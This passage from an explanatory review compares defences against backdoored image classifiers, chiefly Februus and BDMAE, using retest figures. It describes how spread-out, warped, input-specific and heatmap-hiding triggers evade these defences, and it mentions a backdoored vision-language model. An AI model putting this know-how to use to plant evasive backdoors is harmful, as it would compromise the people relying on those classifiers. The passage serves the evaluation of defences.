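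With the ResNet50, Februus gains 89.5 points on triggered photographs and loses 30 on clean ones. By the break-even calculation used for the traffic signs, it would reduce the total number of errors only if more than a quarter of all photographs carried a trigger, which is unrealistic at an office door.

The VGG-16 result is harder to explain because Doan and colleagues used the same architecture. But their network started out as a face recogniser, while Sun and colleagues started from networks trained on the general photographs of ImageNet. Starting with good face filters may change how a network concentrates its evidence. The triggers and heatmap methods also differed, so the two tests share little beyond the architecture and the source of the faces.

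### What each threshold costs

Sun and colleagues also list the results at each threshold in a table, which covers one trigger, a single coloured pixel, on two datasets. Both tests use a ResNet18 network and GradCAM++ heatmaps.

| Dataset | Removal threshold | Clean accuracy | Recovered accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No Februus | 93.7% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 74.7% | 91.2% | 0.9% |
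| CIFAR-10 | 0.7 | 85.1% | 90.8% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8 | 90.8% | 66.0% | 29.5% |
| German signs | No Februus | 98.7% | 0.0% | 100% |
| German signs | 0.6 | 65.2% | 45.3% | 33.5% |
| German signs | 0.7 | 80.3% | 40.8% | 50.8% |
| German signs | 0.8 | 91.3% | 28.4% | 69.3% |

On CIFAR-10, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.7 is reasonable if attacks are a serious concern. It lowers clean accuracy by 5.7 points and prevents most of the remaining attacks. Lowering the threshold further to 0.6 reduces clean accuracy by another 10.4 points and attack success by only 1.5.

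No setting works for the signs. At a threshold of 0.6, the network with Februus misclassifies more than a third of clean signs, and the attack still succeeds on a third of triggered ones. A strong blur did far better, with a clean accuracy of 97.9%, a recovered accuracy of 97.3% and an attack success rate of 0.2%, because this trigger is a single pixel that disappears when averaged with its neighbours. On the faces with the ResNet50, a strong blur left an average attack success rate of 89.4%, so blurring is not a general replacement for Februus.

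A larger hole does not always help with triggered images either. With a coloured 3 by 3 square on the German signs, recovered accuracy was 70.2% at a threshold of 0.8 and 89.1% at 0.7, but fell to 86.2% at 0.6, even though attack success continued to fall, from 4.3% to 0.9%. At 0.6, the hole was presumably removing more of the sign than of the trigger.

In the first version of their paper, Sun and colleagues attribute the poor results on small images to the heatmap's low resolution. That can't be the whole explanation, because CIFAR-10 images are the same size as the German signs and both tests used a ResNet18. With XGradCAM at a threshold of 0.6, clean accuracy fell by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 but by 25.7 on the signs. The content of the images probably matters more here, since recognizing signs depends on small details.

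### The original tuning rule on these networks

Readers can also use these tables to check what would have happened under the 2020 rule, which picks the lowest threshold that reduces clean accuracy by less than 2 points.

For the single coloured pixel on CIFAR-10, the rule works fairly well with XGradCAM. Even the lowest value tried, 0.6, lowers accuracy by only 1.6 points and leaves an attack success rate of 7.8%. With GradCAM++, none of the three values qualifies, since even 0.8 lowers accuracy by 2.9 points. On the German signs with the same trigger, no value qualifies with either variant. The defender would have to go above 0.8, where even more attacks would probably succeed.

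The result for faces is worse. The first version of the retest, which gives figures for each icon on a VGG-16, shows that clean accuracy with XGradCAM falls by 1.3 to 2.1 points at a threshold of 0.8 and by considerably more at 0.7. A defender who followed the rule would therefore choose 0.8 or slightly more, and the small loss on clean images would suggest that Februus was ready for use. But at 0.8 the attack still succeeded 67.5%, 82.3%, 88.7% and 99.96% of the time with the four icons for which success can be compared.

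At a threshold of 0.7, which Doan and colleagues used for faces, the same four icons succeeded on 1.5% to 91.1% of images. With GradCAM++, the range was 1.3% to 53.9%. How well a given threshold works therefore depends heavily on the attacker's choice of icon, which the defender does not know.

A small change in the threshold can also determine whether Februus blocks an attack. On a ResNet18 trained on faces, again with XGradCAM, the attack using one icon as its trigger succeeded on 0.13% of images at a threshold of 0.7 and on 98.87% at 0.8. Perhaps the hottest part of the heatmap lay just beside the icon, so the smaller region removed at 0.8 missed it. A threshold of 0.7 was not a usable alternative, because clean accuracy there was 29.4%, compared with 94.0% without Februus.

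The retest may have been unfair to Februus for three other icons on this ResNet18. Clean accuracy roughly doubled with each increase in the threshold, from 15% at 0.6 to 29% at 0.7 and about 57% at 0.8, where the attacks still succeeded at most 0.04% of the time. A threshold of 0.9 might have raised clean accuracy much further and still removed these triggers. Sun and colleagues chose the best of three thresholds for each attack, but they tested none above 0.8.

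### A second baseline on CIFAR-10

Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022) studied backdoors that also falsify the heatmap in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, but they first ran Februus on an ordinary backdoor for comparison. They used a ResNet20 for CIFAR-10, and their standard trigger was a white square with a black border, 4 by 4 pixels including the border.

Februus reduced attack success from 100% to 6.6% and accuracy from 92.1% to 84.8%. The table with these figures does not specify which images the accuracy was measured on. It is probably clean accuracy, since the paper's other tables report accuracy on images without the trigger next to attack success. If so, Februus almost doubled the error rate on clean images, from 7.9% to 15.2%. Noppel and colleagues do not report recovered accuracy or the threshold they used, though they mention that the threshold trades accuracy against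 attack success.

Both figures are much worse than the 2020 figures for CIFAR-10. A coarser heatmap cannot explain the difference, because a ResNet20 usually ends with 8 by 8 feature maps, the same size as those in the small network from 2020. Each cell covers 4 by 4 pixels, which is the size of the trigger.

### Possible reasons for the gap

Network depth is the most obvious possible explanation, because the small network did well and the deeper ones mostly did worse. Heatmap cells in deeper networks usually depend on wider windows of the image, so they show position less precisely. But depth alone does not explain the results. When a ResNet18 was tested with XGradCAM at a threshold of 0.6 against a coloured 3 by 3 square on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 92.2%. Recovered accuracy was 92.9% and attack success was 1.0%, nearly as good as in 2020.

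When the square was white instead of coloured, the attack success rate was 17.7% with the same network, heatmap method and threshold. It was 7.8% for a single coloured pixel and 0.8% for a coloured 2 by 2 square. Smaller triggers were not consistently harder to remove, and colour mattered at least as much as size. White patches occur naturally in many photographs, so the network may have learned to recognise the white square partly by its position or surroundings, which would spread the heatmap. Sun and colleagues do not test this explanation.

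The loss of clean accuracy depends on the heatmap method, so a threshold tuned for one method is of little use for another. In the CIFAR-10 test with a single coloured pixel as the trigger, a threshold of 0.6 left a clean accuracy of 92.0% with XGradCAM and 74.7% with GradCAM++.

It is less clear that replacing Grad-CAM with XGradCAM made Februus worse. A standard ResNet averages each of its final feature maps and passes the averages to a single linear layer, so the gradient is the same in every cell of a map. XGradCAM's weighting of the cells then has no effect, and its heatmap at this layer is identical to Grad-CAM's. If the best layer was the last one, the original method would have given the same results for the ResNets. The two methods can differ at earlier layers, and in a VGG-16 they can differ even at the last layer.

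Both retests used Februus as a baseline in papers with other aims, so neither group had much reason to spend weeks tuning it. A defender who trained a new inpainter and tried more closely spaced thresholds might do better on clean images, but would have to choose the threshold without seeing the trigger.

A cleaner test could use the backdoored networks that Doan and colleagues released. Running XGradCAM and GradCAM++ on them with the original triggers and inpainters would isolate the effect of the heatmap method. Testing the small icons on the original face network would isolate the effect of the triggers. Neither retest reports such an experiment.

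## Triggers that are not one compact patch

Februus relies on the trigger covering a small part of the image and on the heatmap peaking there. If the trigger covers most of the image, cutting it out destroys the picture. If the heatmap peaks somewhere else, Februus removes something harmless and leaves the trigger in place. Nearly all the triggers described so far were compact patches, but an attacker who controls the training can choose a different kind.

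### How a spread-out trigger defeats the repair

A blended trigger covers the whole image faintly. The attacker mixes each picture x with a second image ρ, which can be random noise or a photograph:

x′ = (1 − α) · x + α · ρ

With α = 0.1, a pixel of brightness 200 mixed with a trigger pixel of brightness 50 becomes 185, which few people would notice. In the formula for a stamped trigger, the mask b was 1 at a few pixels and 0 everywhere else. Here it is effectively 0.1 everywhere, so every pixel is 90% original and 10% trigger. Someone who knew ρ and α could calculate the original picture, but Februus can only keep or discard each pixel.

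*HaS-Nets* (2020), a paper on another backdoor defence, predicted that a trigger of this kind would make the heatmap highlight much of the image, leaving the GAN too little to rebuild it from. Februus can also remove too small an area. It scales every heatmap to a maximum of 1, so only a few cells may exceed the removal threshold even when the evidence is spread over the whole picture. Februus then makes a small hole and leaves most of the trigger in the image.

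The inpainter cannot remove a faint trigger pattern that extends beyond the hole, because it changes only the pixels inside the hole. It fills the hole using the surrounding pixels, which also carry the trigger, but it may not continue the pattern there because it was trained on clean images.

With a warping trigger, the attacker bends the image slightly, as if it were printed on rubber. The trigger is the shift in the image's own content, so there is no foreign object to cut out.

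Scattered fragments cause a different problem. Suppose a trigger has four pieces, which reach 1.0, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 on the heatmap. A threshold of 0.7 removes only the first two, while a threshold of 0.4 removes all four along with everything else above 0.4. Because the heatmap grid is coarse, removing the pieces can also remove much more of the image than they cover. Four squares of 3 by 3 pixels cover only 3.5% of a 32 by 32 image, but if they are in the corners of a 4 by 4 heatmap, removing their cells removes a quarter of the image.

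### Blended, warped and input-specific triggers

Do, Harikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses via Input Filtering*, ran Februus as a baseline for their own defence, using five kinds of trigger. The first was a small square of random pixels, with 20 different squares for each network. The second and third were noise and photographs, blended faintly into the image (α = 0.1). The fourth was an input-specific pattern, generated separately for each image, and the fifth was a warping of the image. Without a defence, every attack succeeded at least 98.7% of the time.

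The table shows the attack success rate after Februus has processed the images. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits, and CelebA contains celebrity faces, here sorted into eight classes by make-up, smile and open mouth.

| Dataset | Patches | Blended noise | Blended photographs | Input-specific | Warping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.2% | 100% | 100% | 92.4% | 80.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12.6% | 43.6% | 92.7% | 49.5% | 98.7% |
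| German signs | 21.0% | 75.8% | 97.8% | 70.0% | 70.1% |
| CelebA | 43.0% | 93.3% | 98.6% | 99.98% | 97.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the German traffic signs and CelebA, Februus did much better against patches than against other kinds of trigger. Do and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM is suitable only for finding patch-like triggers. The MNIST results are little help in judging the effect of trigger shape, because even patches still worked 96.2% of the time with Februus in place. The CelebA attack success rates are somewhat too high, because the network is only about 79% accurate without any defence and some of its ordinary mistakes put images in the target class.

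For blended noise on CIFAR-10, the drop in attack success to 43.6% overstates the recovery, because the network classified only about 16% of these images correctly and put around 40% in other wrong classes. Recovered accuracy for warped images was about 11%, but this figure is inflated because it includes images that already belong to the target class. These make up about a tenth of CIFAR-10 and get the right label when the attack succeeds.

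Do and colleagues tested a slightly modified version of Februus, which filled the holes with a standard function from OpenCV, an image-processing library, because the original developers had released no code for training the GAN. For every attack, Do and colleagues used the heatmap layer and removal threshold that had given the best recovered accuracy against patches.

These choices probably explain much of the drop in accuracy on clean images, which was 27 to 56 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 21 to 43 points on the German signs. These ranges include networks without any backdoor, which lost 33 and 42 points. A good inpainter and a threshold tuned on clean images should do far less harm.

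Better inpainting models are less likely to stop the blended and warped triggers, because a better filling changes nothing outside the hole. The 2020 tuning rule would also have required smaller holes, leaving more of the trigger in the picture. Such triggers can still be removed, however. One of Do and colleagues' filters, which redraws the whole image, reduced attack success on the German traffic signs to at most 7.5% for all five kinds of trigger, although it needs labelled images for training.

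### Curves, corner squares and moving patches

In the first version of their paper, Sun and colleagues tested two attacks whose triggers fall between a single patch and a full-image pattern. One is the input-specific attack that Do and colleagues used, and the other places a 3 by 3 checkerboard in each corner of the image. They used ResNet18 networks with the original GAN inpainters and, as in their other tests, picked the best of three thresholds for each attack.

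| Trigger and dataset | Heatmap | Clean accuracy with Februus | Recovered accuracy | Attack success with Februus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input-specific, CIFAR-10 | XGradCAM | 91.7% | 30.0% | 68.2% |
| Input-specific, CIFAR-10 | GradCAM++ | 77.9% | 55.8% | 35.9% |
| Input-specific, German signs | XGradCAM | 68.4% | 72.5% | 24.8% |
| Input-specific, German signs | GradCAM++ | 49.8% | 84.1% | 12.2% |
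| Corner checkerboards, CIFAR-10 | XGradCAM | 92.6% | 63.7% | 33.9% |
| Corner checkerboards, CIFAR-10 | GradCAM++ | 83.3% | 85.8% | 10.4% |
| Corner checkerboards, German signs | XGradCAM | 86.9% | 85.5% | 12.5% |
| Corner checkerboards, German signs | GradCAM++ | 82.5% | 83.7% | 14.0% |

Februus blocked the input-specific attack more often on the signs than on CIFAR-10, possibly because the triggers were patches of colour on the signs and irregular curves on CIFAR-10. A patch that changes from one image to the next is still compact in each of them, so a heatmap computed for each image can find it. But Februus with GradCAM++ also reduced the network's accuracy on clean signs from 98.0% to 49.8%.

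Do and colleagues measured a much higher success rate, 70.0%, for the same attack on the German signs. They reused settings chosen for patches, whereas Sun and colleagues fitted the threshold to each attack. Sun and colleagues' figures are therefore closer to Februus's best possible performance, and a defender who has to set the threshold before knowing the attack would probably get worse results.

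Partial removal was a particular problem with the corner checkerboards. On CIFAR-10, XGradCAM kept clean accuracy within 2 points of its original 94.5%, but a third of the attacks still worked. GradCAM++ stopped most of those but lowered clean accuracy by another 9 points. Doan and colleagues had reported an attack success rate of only 0.32% for triggers in several pieces on faces, where the images are larger and the heatmap is much finer.

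Removing only some pieces of a trigger can be enough, as it may have been on the faces. Sun and colleagues used their own method to repair a picture of a dog, which removed the trigger's red line but left a blue one, and the network labelled the dog correctly. But a defender using Februus can't know which pieces matter.

Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) varied both the pattern and the position of the trigger on CIFAR-10 in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. Their three attacks still succeeded about 72% to 82% of the time after Februus processed the images, compared with 0.25% for a fixed trigger.

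### Whether these triggers are a fair test

Doan and colleagues set out to stop physical, input-agnostic triggers, and they explicitly exclude triggers that consist of noise. The blended, warped and input-specific attacks fall outside that scope, so Februus's failures against them do not contradict the 2020 results.

The restriction to compact patches is reasonable for a car. Anyone can put a sticker on a stop sign, but an attacker who wants to blend in another photograph or warp the picture precisely would normally have to alter the image after the camera takes it. An attacker with that much access to a car's computer has simpler ways to cause a crash. The restriction is less reasonable for a website that checks uploaded photographs, because users control every pixel of the files they upload.

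A defender who receives a trained network can't tell which kind of trigger the attacker chose. Restricting the defence to physical triggers therefore makes sense only if the defender controls the path from the camera to the classifier.

Scattered pieces are harder to dismiss. Someone could put four small stickers on a sign as easily as one.

### Networks trained to hide the trigger

The attacks above mostly change the trigger. An attacker who knows that the defender uses Grad-CAM can also train the network so that the heatmap does not highlight the trigger, even when the trigger is an ordinary sticker. Doan and colleagues tested this on the Belgian signs. When they put only weak pressure on the network to hide the trigger, Februus worked about as well as before. As they increased the pressure, the network became less accurate and the attack succeeded less often.

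The network's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its answer, also fell to below 20% on average. Doan and colleagues argue that this would reveal the attack, because a buyer would notice such low confidence in a sign classifier. Other versions of the training led to similar trends.

Februus also tests whether adding noise to triggered images can mislead the heatmap without retraining the network. The attack failed because enough noise to move the heatmap away from the trigger also made the network ignore the trigger. For attacks that alter only the trigger, the paper cites Chou and colleagues' finding that changes confined to a patch leave the heatmap focused on that patch. A successful attack would therefore probably have to start during training, which Februus assumes the attacker controls.

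These experiments are weaker evidence than the tests on ordinary triggers. The training experiment used a single small dataset, and the people who built the defence also designed the attack. They found no good compromise between hiding the trigger and keeping the network accurate, but one may still exist. Noppel and colleagues later produced CIFAR-10 networks whose backdoors still worked 100% of the time after Februus. Without the defence, these networks' accuracy on clean images was within one percentage point of that of a network with an ordinary backdoor.

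A buyer therefore can't count on poor accuracy to expose a hidden trigger. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) presents a defence against attacks that falsify heatmaps, and reports that the defence considerably reduces both the error in the heatmaps and the attack success rate. Februus has no such protection on its own, so a defender who wants it must run and test a second method.

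### What a clean-looking heatmap means

A heatmap that peaks on a sticker instead of the lettering of a stop sign is good evidence that something is wrong. A peak on the lettering is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, and how much weaker depends on which triggers the attacker might have used.

In a hypothetical example, 1% of pictures contain a trigger, and a person checking heatmaps wrongly flags 5% of clean pictures as suspicious. If the triggers are compact and the person notices 95% of them, a normal-looking heatmap lowers the chance that a picture contains a trigger from 1% to about 0.05%. If the attacker hides the trigger so well that its heatmaps look suspicious just as often as those of clean pictures, the chance stays at 1%. An attacker who knows about the check therefore has good reason to hide the trigger this way.

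An unchanged classification after the repair calls for the same caution. In one version of their defence, Do and colleagues classify each image with and without their filter and reject it if the results differ. On the German signs, with one of their filters, this missed at most 7.9% of triggered images and wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of clean ones. With Februus as the filter, the comparison would have missed about 98% of the signs with a photograph blended in, because the network still assigned them to the attacker's chosen class after the repair.

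A user can take a normal heatmap as evidence against a compact trigger, provided that nobody trained the network to hide one. This is difficult to check for a network from an untrusted supplier. The heatmap is computed from weights the supplier trained, so it isn't independent evidence of whether the network is safe.

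## Restoring with a masked autoencoder and no access to the model

Sun and colleagues designed Blind Defense with Masked Autoencoder (BDMAE), a defence that does not need the classifier's weights. "Blind" means that the defender does not know whether the classifier has a backdoor or whether a given picture contains a trigger. The defender sends pictures to the classifier and receives only labels, not confidence scores.

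The inpainter is a public masked autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct a picture from a small visible part of it. It was trained on ImageNet, and Sun and colleagues used it unchanged for traffic signs and faces. The defender therefore needs no training images, labelled test set or GAN for each new task. The researchers tested a base model with 12 encoder layers and a large one with 24.

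The autoencoder works on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into a 14 by 14 grid of patches. BDMAE enlarges smaller pictures to this size and shrinks the result afterwards. On a German traffic sign, each patch covers about 2.3 by 2.3 of the original pixels, whereas a cell of Februus's heatmap covered 8 by 8. This makes BDMAE much more precise for stickers on small pictures.

### Two scores for each patch

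BDMAE first hides 75% of the patches at random, 147 out of 196, and reconstructs them with the autoencoder from the other 49. It does this 25 times, in five groups of five. A trigger is unrelated to the rest of the image, so the autoencoder is unlikely to reproduce it in a hidden patch, which gives BDMAE two ways to find the trigger.

One is to compare the reconstruction with the original. Within each group, BDMAE merges the five reconstructions into one picture, using only patches that were hidden, so that no original pixels slip through. It then computes the structural similarity (SSIM) around each point. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two small windows and is 1 for a perfect match. The image-based score of a patch is

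S_image = average over the 5 groups of (1 − SSIM)

where BDMAE has resized the SSIM map to the 14 by 14 grid. A well-reconstructed patch of background with an SSIM of 0.9 scores 0.1. A sticker that the autoencoder replaced with plain metal might have an SSIM of −0.2 and score 1.2.

The other way is to ask the classifier. If hiding some patches changes the label, the trigger may have been among them. For patch p, the label-based score is

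S_label(p) = (number of masks that hid p and changed the label) / (number of masks)

For example, an image of a stop sign might be divided into only four patches, A to D, with a sticker on D that makes the classifier output "speed limit". Each mask hides three of the four patches.

| Mask | Hidden patches | New label | Changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, D | Stop | Yes |
| 2 | A, C, D | Stop | Yes |
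| 3 | B, C, D | Stop | Yes |
| 4 | A, B, C | Speed limit | No |

All three masks that changed the label hid patch D, so it scores 3/4 = 0.75. Two of them hid each of the other patches, which score 0.5. The sticker has the highest score, but the clean patches also score high because when a mask that hides most of the picture changes the label, it raises the score of every patch it hides.

This score works less well on large triggers. Suppose the sticker covers four patches of the full grid and any visible quarter of it still activates the backdoor. A random mask hides all four patches about 31% of the time, or in about 8 of 25 attempts. With nine patches, this falls to about 7%, or fewer than 2 of 25 attempts. The image-based score works less well on small triggers, because a single odd pixel barely changes the similarity of the window around it.

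Sun and colleagues ran BDMAE with each score alone and with both. The table shows the remaining attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 and the base autoencoder.

| Trigger | Image-based score only | Label-based score only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One coloured pixel | 20.0% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| 3 × 3 checkerboard | 4.0% | 19.7% | 3.0% |
| 7 × 7 checkerboard | 0.6% | 60.1% | 0.9% |
| Checkerboards in all four corners | 0.4% | 25.6% | 0.4% |
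| Input-specific curves | 5.2% | 70.9% | 10.5% |

In most rows, the combination is about as good as the better of the two scores. With the input-specific curves, including the label-based score makes the results somewhat worse, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger is still much safer using both.

### Favouring connected patches

The first scores are noisy, because the masks fall anywhere and real triggers usually form connected shapes. BDMAE therefore spends ten more rounds on each score, looking only at the most suspicious patches. In each round it selects half of these suspects to hide. It starts with the highest-scoring patch and keeps adding the patch with the largest value of

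(S(p) + 0.5 if p touches a patch already selected) × a random number between 0 and 1

The bonus of 0.5 makes the selection grow in clumps, and the random factor lets it try different clumps.

If hiding the selected half changes the label, BDMAE raises the scores of the hidden suspects by 0.05 and lowers those of the visible ones by 0.05. If the label stays the same, it does the reverse. In the example above, if A and D are the suspects, hiding D changes the label, so D's score rises and A's falls. Hiding A doesn't change the label, so D's score also rises and A's falls. Each round widens the gap between their scores by 0.1, so ten rounds widen it from 0.25 to 1.25.

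The bonus matters most for irregularly shaped triggers. Without it, recovered accuracy dropped on the input-specific triggers. The rounds test only whether hiding part of the image changes the label, so parts of a trigger that don't affect the label lose their high scores.

### Five thresholds instead of one

BDMAE averages the two refined scores and hides every patch whose average is above a threshold. Februus uses one threshold, but BDMAE uses five (0.6, 0.55, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.4) and reconstructs the image once for each. It then merges the five reconstructions by averaging, at each pixel, only those in which that pixel was hidden. For example, a patch with a score of 0.58 is hidden four times, so its new content is the average of four reconstructions. A patch with a score of 0.42 is hidden once and takes its content from that reconstruction, while a patch with a score of 0.35 is never hidden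 and keeps its original pixels.

The merged picture therefore replaces everything above 0.4. The higher thresholds change what fills the hole but do not shrink it. BDMAE in effect always makes the large hole, so merging is less of a compromise between small and large holes than it seems.

Februus could not use such a low threshold on most tasks because it cut too much out of clean pictures. BDMAE mostly can because it does not stretch its scores to a maximum of 1 as Februus does. If the autoencoder reconstructs a clean picture well and the label rarely changes, all the scores can stay below 0.4, and BDMAE passes the picture to the classifier unchanged.

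Sun and colleagues tested how much the refinement contributes by replacing the five thresholds with a single fixed one, which they varied from 0.1 to 0.9. They plotted accuracy for three randomly chosen attacks on each dataset. Before refinement, only a narrow range of thresholds worked well, and the range differed between attacks, which is the problem a defender has with Februus. Refinement widened the good ranges, which made it easier to find thresholds that suit every attack. They used the same settings in all their experiments.

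If more than 25% of the patches exceed the lowest threshold, BDMAE raises all five thresholds until no more than 25% (49 patches) do. This protects detailed pictures, where scores tend to be high. However, it also means BDMAE cannot remove all of a trigger that covers more than a quarter of the picture.

### Results on small pictures and faces

The table gives results with the large autoencoder. The CIFAR-10 and traffic-sign figures are averages over six triggers, which are coloured or white squares one to three pixels wide. The face figures are averages over five icons.

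| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy without BDMAE | Clean accuracy with BDMAE | Recovered accuracy | Attack success with BDMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 91.1% | 0.8% |
| German signs, ResNet18 | 98.4% | 98.4% | 95.9% | 0.9% |
| Faces, ResNet50 | 95.5% | 92.9% | 91.8% | 2.2% |
| Faces, ResNet18 | 94.0% | 90.5% | 88.0% | 4.6% |
| Faces, VGG-16 | 91.5% | 85.5% | 85.3% | 4.5% |

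The result is most striking for signs, where clean accuracy fell by only 0.04 percentage points, while Februus had lost at least 5 points with a single coloured pixel on the same kind of network. BDMAE evidently leaves the digits on clean signs unchanged most of the time.

The loss is larger on faces, between 2.6 and 6 points. One icon was also harder to remove than the averages suggest, and it is the same one Februus had trouble with. On the ResNet18 it still worked on 15.7% of the pictures, which is too many for a door lock, compared with at most 5.3% for the other four icons.

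These are the developers' own tests, as were the 2020 tests of Februus. But the newer tests cover more networks and triggers, and they didn't adjust BDMAE to each attack, while the Februus results use the best of three thresholds for each attack.

### ImageNet, where clean pictures suffer

BDMAE does worst on ImageNet photographs, even though its autoencoder was trained on them. On ImageNet100, a subset with 100 classes, clean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 69.5% with the large autoencoder and to about 59% with the base one.

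The attacks mostly failed. A trigger of a single coloured pixel still worked on 0.5% of the ImageNet100 pictures, and accuracy on the triggered pictures recovered to 73.8%. So BDMAE with the large model again did better on triggered pictures than on clean ones, as Februus often had.

The damage does not depend on there being a backdoor. Sun and colleagues also ran the defence on networks without one.

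| ImageNet subset | Clean accuracy without BDMAE | With BDMAE (large) | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 classes | 89.8% | 85.3% | 4.5 |
| 50 classes | 84.2% | 72.5% | 11.7 |
| 100 classes | 82.7% | 69.8% | 12.9 |

Sun and colleagues trace the problem to the image-based score. In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the autoencoder blurs or loses fine detail such as small edges. SSIM is low there, so harmless texture gets a high score. The 25% limit reduces this problem but doesn't solve it, and without the limit, clean accuracy on ImageNet100 was about 63%. Accuracy falls more when there are more classes, probably because more of them look alike, and a classifier needs more of the detail that BDMAE paints over to tell 100 classes apart.

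On ImageNet100, using the label-based score alone gave a clean accuracy of about 73%, nearly 4 points higher than using both scores, and slightly lower attack success. A defender with large photographs could therefore safely drop the image-based score against the small triggers in these tests, but the CIFAR-10 results suggest that this would fail against larger triggers.

Simple treatments can also work better here for some triggers. ShrinkPad shrinks the picture slightly and pads the border. In the test with the coloured pixel, its stronger setting kept clean accuracy at 76.7% and cut attack success to 2.3%. When the trigger was one of the icons, however, the attack still worked 68.0% of the time, compared with 0.4% for BDMAE.

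### Triggers that change from picture to picture

Input-specific triggers, again curves on CIFAR-10 and patches of colour on the signs, were the hardest attack in the small-picture tests.

| Dataset and autoencoder | Clean accuracy with BDMAE | Recovered accuracy | Attack success with BDMAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, base | 93.0% | 81.8% | 10.5% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 93.1% | 80.0% | 13.0% |
| German signs, base | 97.8% | 76.2% | 21.4% |
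| German signs, large | 98.0% | 70.7% | 27.4% |

With BDMAE, the attack still works on a fifth or a quarter of the signs, which is too many to consider it under control. Februus got this rate down to 12.2% in one setting, but misread half of all clean signs in doing so, so BDMAE is still more usable.

Oddly, the large autoencoder did worse, perhaps because it can fill in the rest of a coloured patch from the part that remains visible. The reconstruction would then resemble the original, and the image-based score would stay low. Sun and colleagues do not test this explanation, but if it is right, better inpainting does not always improve detection.

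BDMAE worked well against checkerboards in the four corners, which had been a problem for Februus. With the large model, attack success was 0.4% on CIFAR-10 and 2.4% on the signs. A finer grid probably helps, since BDMAE can cut out all four squares without removing much else.

### Regenerating the whole picture instead

A defender could repaint the whole picture without searching for the trigger. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds random noise to the picture and then uses a diffusion model to remove it step by step. DiffPure was designed to counter adversarial perturbations, faint changes that fool even a network without a backdoor. The noise overwhelms the perturbation, and the diffusion model produces a clean picture from what is left.

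The right amount of noise is hard to choose. As *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains, too much erases the content of the picture and too little leaves the perturbation in place. Backdoor triggers make this choice harder. A faint perturbation disappears under light noise, but a sticker on a sign can be as large and as sharply drawn as a digit, so noise that erases the sticker is likely to erase the digit too.

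Sun and colleagues' sample pictures show both kinds of failure. DiffPure changed people's expressions and facial features, which a face recogniser needs. On traffic signs it sometimes failed to recover the digits, and in several pictures the trigger was still visible afterwards, though sometimes too distorted to work. The samples don't show how often each failure happens. Two later diffusion defences failed against a patch of 6 by 6 pixels, and *Lite-BD* (2026), which presents another black-box defence, suggests a similar cause, that the diffusion model may have painted the patch back in.

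BDMAE avoids the choice because it treats pixels differently depending on their location. Digits or eyes outside the mask stay unchanged. The autoencoder receives none of the original pixels inside the mask, whereas DiffPure always starts from a noisy copy of the trigger. If the mask covers the whole trigger, BDMAE therefore has no remnant of it to restore.

BDMAE depends on its mask covering the trigger. A trigger that the mask misses stays at full strength, whereas noise over the whole image would at least have weakened it. BDMAE also can't remove a faint pattern spread over the entire image, and Sun and colleagues limit their claims to local patches, leaving global triggers to future work.

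### Tests by other groups

In *REFINE*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) ran BDMAE against a patch trigger on CIFAR-10 and varied the share of the picture that it hides. Hiding more lowered both attack success and clean accuracy. Februus's threshold involves the same trade-off. Sun and colleagues fix the share at 75%, which may work well for many tasks, but a defender without triggered pictures can't check that choice.

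*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested BDMAE on LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images. The trigger was a patch 30 pixels across in the upper left corner. On one set of questions, the attack still worked 88.3% of the time after BDMAE, and the score for answers about clean images fell from 62.9 to 29.3. BDMAE did better on image captioning, where the attack success rate was 27.0% and caption quality fell only slightly.

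However, the experiment tested only half of BDMAE, the image-based score, because the label-based score was made for classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Sun and colleagues had already found the image-based score weak on large photographs. On ImageNet100 with the large autoencoder, one icon trigger still worked 31.8% of the time with the image-based score, compared with 0.1% with the label-based score. The result is therefore weak evidence against the full method on classifiers, but a reason for caution about using it on models that answer in free text. A defender could check whether two answers mean the same thing, but would need another model to judge them.

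### What each picture costs

With Sun and colleagues' settings, the work for one picture adds up as follows.

| Step | Reconstructions | Classifier queries |
|---|---|---|
| Label of the original picture | 0 | 1 |
| Random masks (5 groups of 5) | 25 | 25 |
| Ten refinement rounds for each of the two scores | 20 | 20 |
| Five thresholds, then the final label | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 47 |

Februus needs one reconstruction, two passes through the classifier and part of a backward pass. A customer who pays a cloud service for each query would pay 47 times as much with BDMAE.

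The October 2023 version of the paper gives no running time. Much of the work can run in parallel, because the 25 random masks are independent of each other, as are the five thresholds. The refinement rounds must run in sequence, because each uses the scores from the previous round. That leaves at least 12 reconstruction steps in a row. If each step, including the classifier's answer, took 20 milliseconds, the total would be 240 milliseconds, well over the 100 that Doan and colleagues considered acceptable for a car. That delay would hardly matter for a website that checks uploaded photographs.

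A defender could save some queries by using fewer groups. Sun and colleagues found that two groups were enough for the image-based score and that only the label-based score gained from more. But the label-based score is the one that uses the queries, so reducing its groups makes the search noisier for the small triggers that the image-based score tends to miss.

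## Inpainting suspicious segments with diffusion models

BDMAE searches for triggers on a grid of equal patches, which rarely match the outline of a sticker. TRIM, a defence that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy presented in September 2026, instead divides the image along the outlines of objects. It uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public network that marks objects and their parts without having to identify them. A sticker has a clear outline, so it should get its own segment.

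Like BDMAE, TRIM needs only the classifier's labels. It works as follows:

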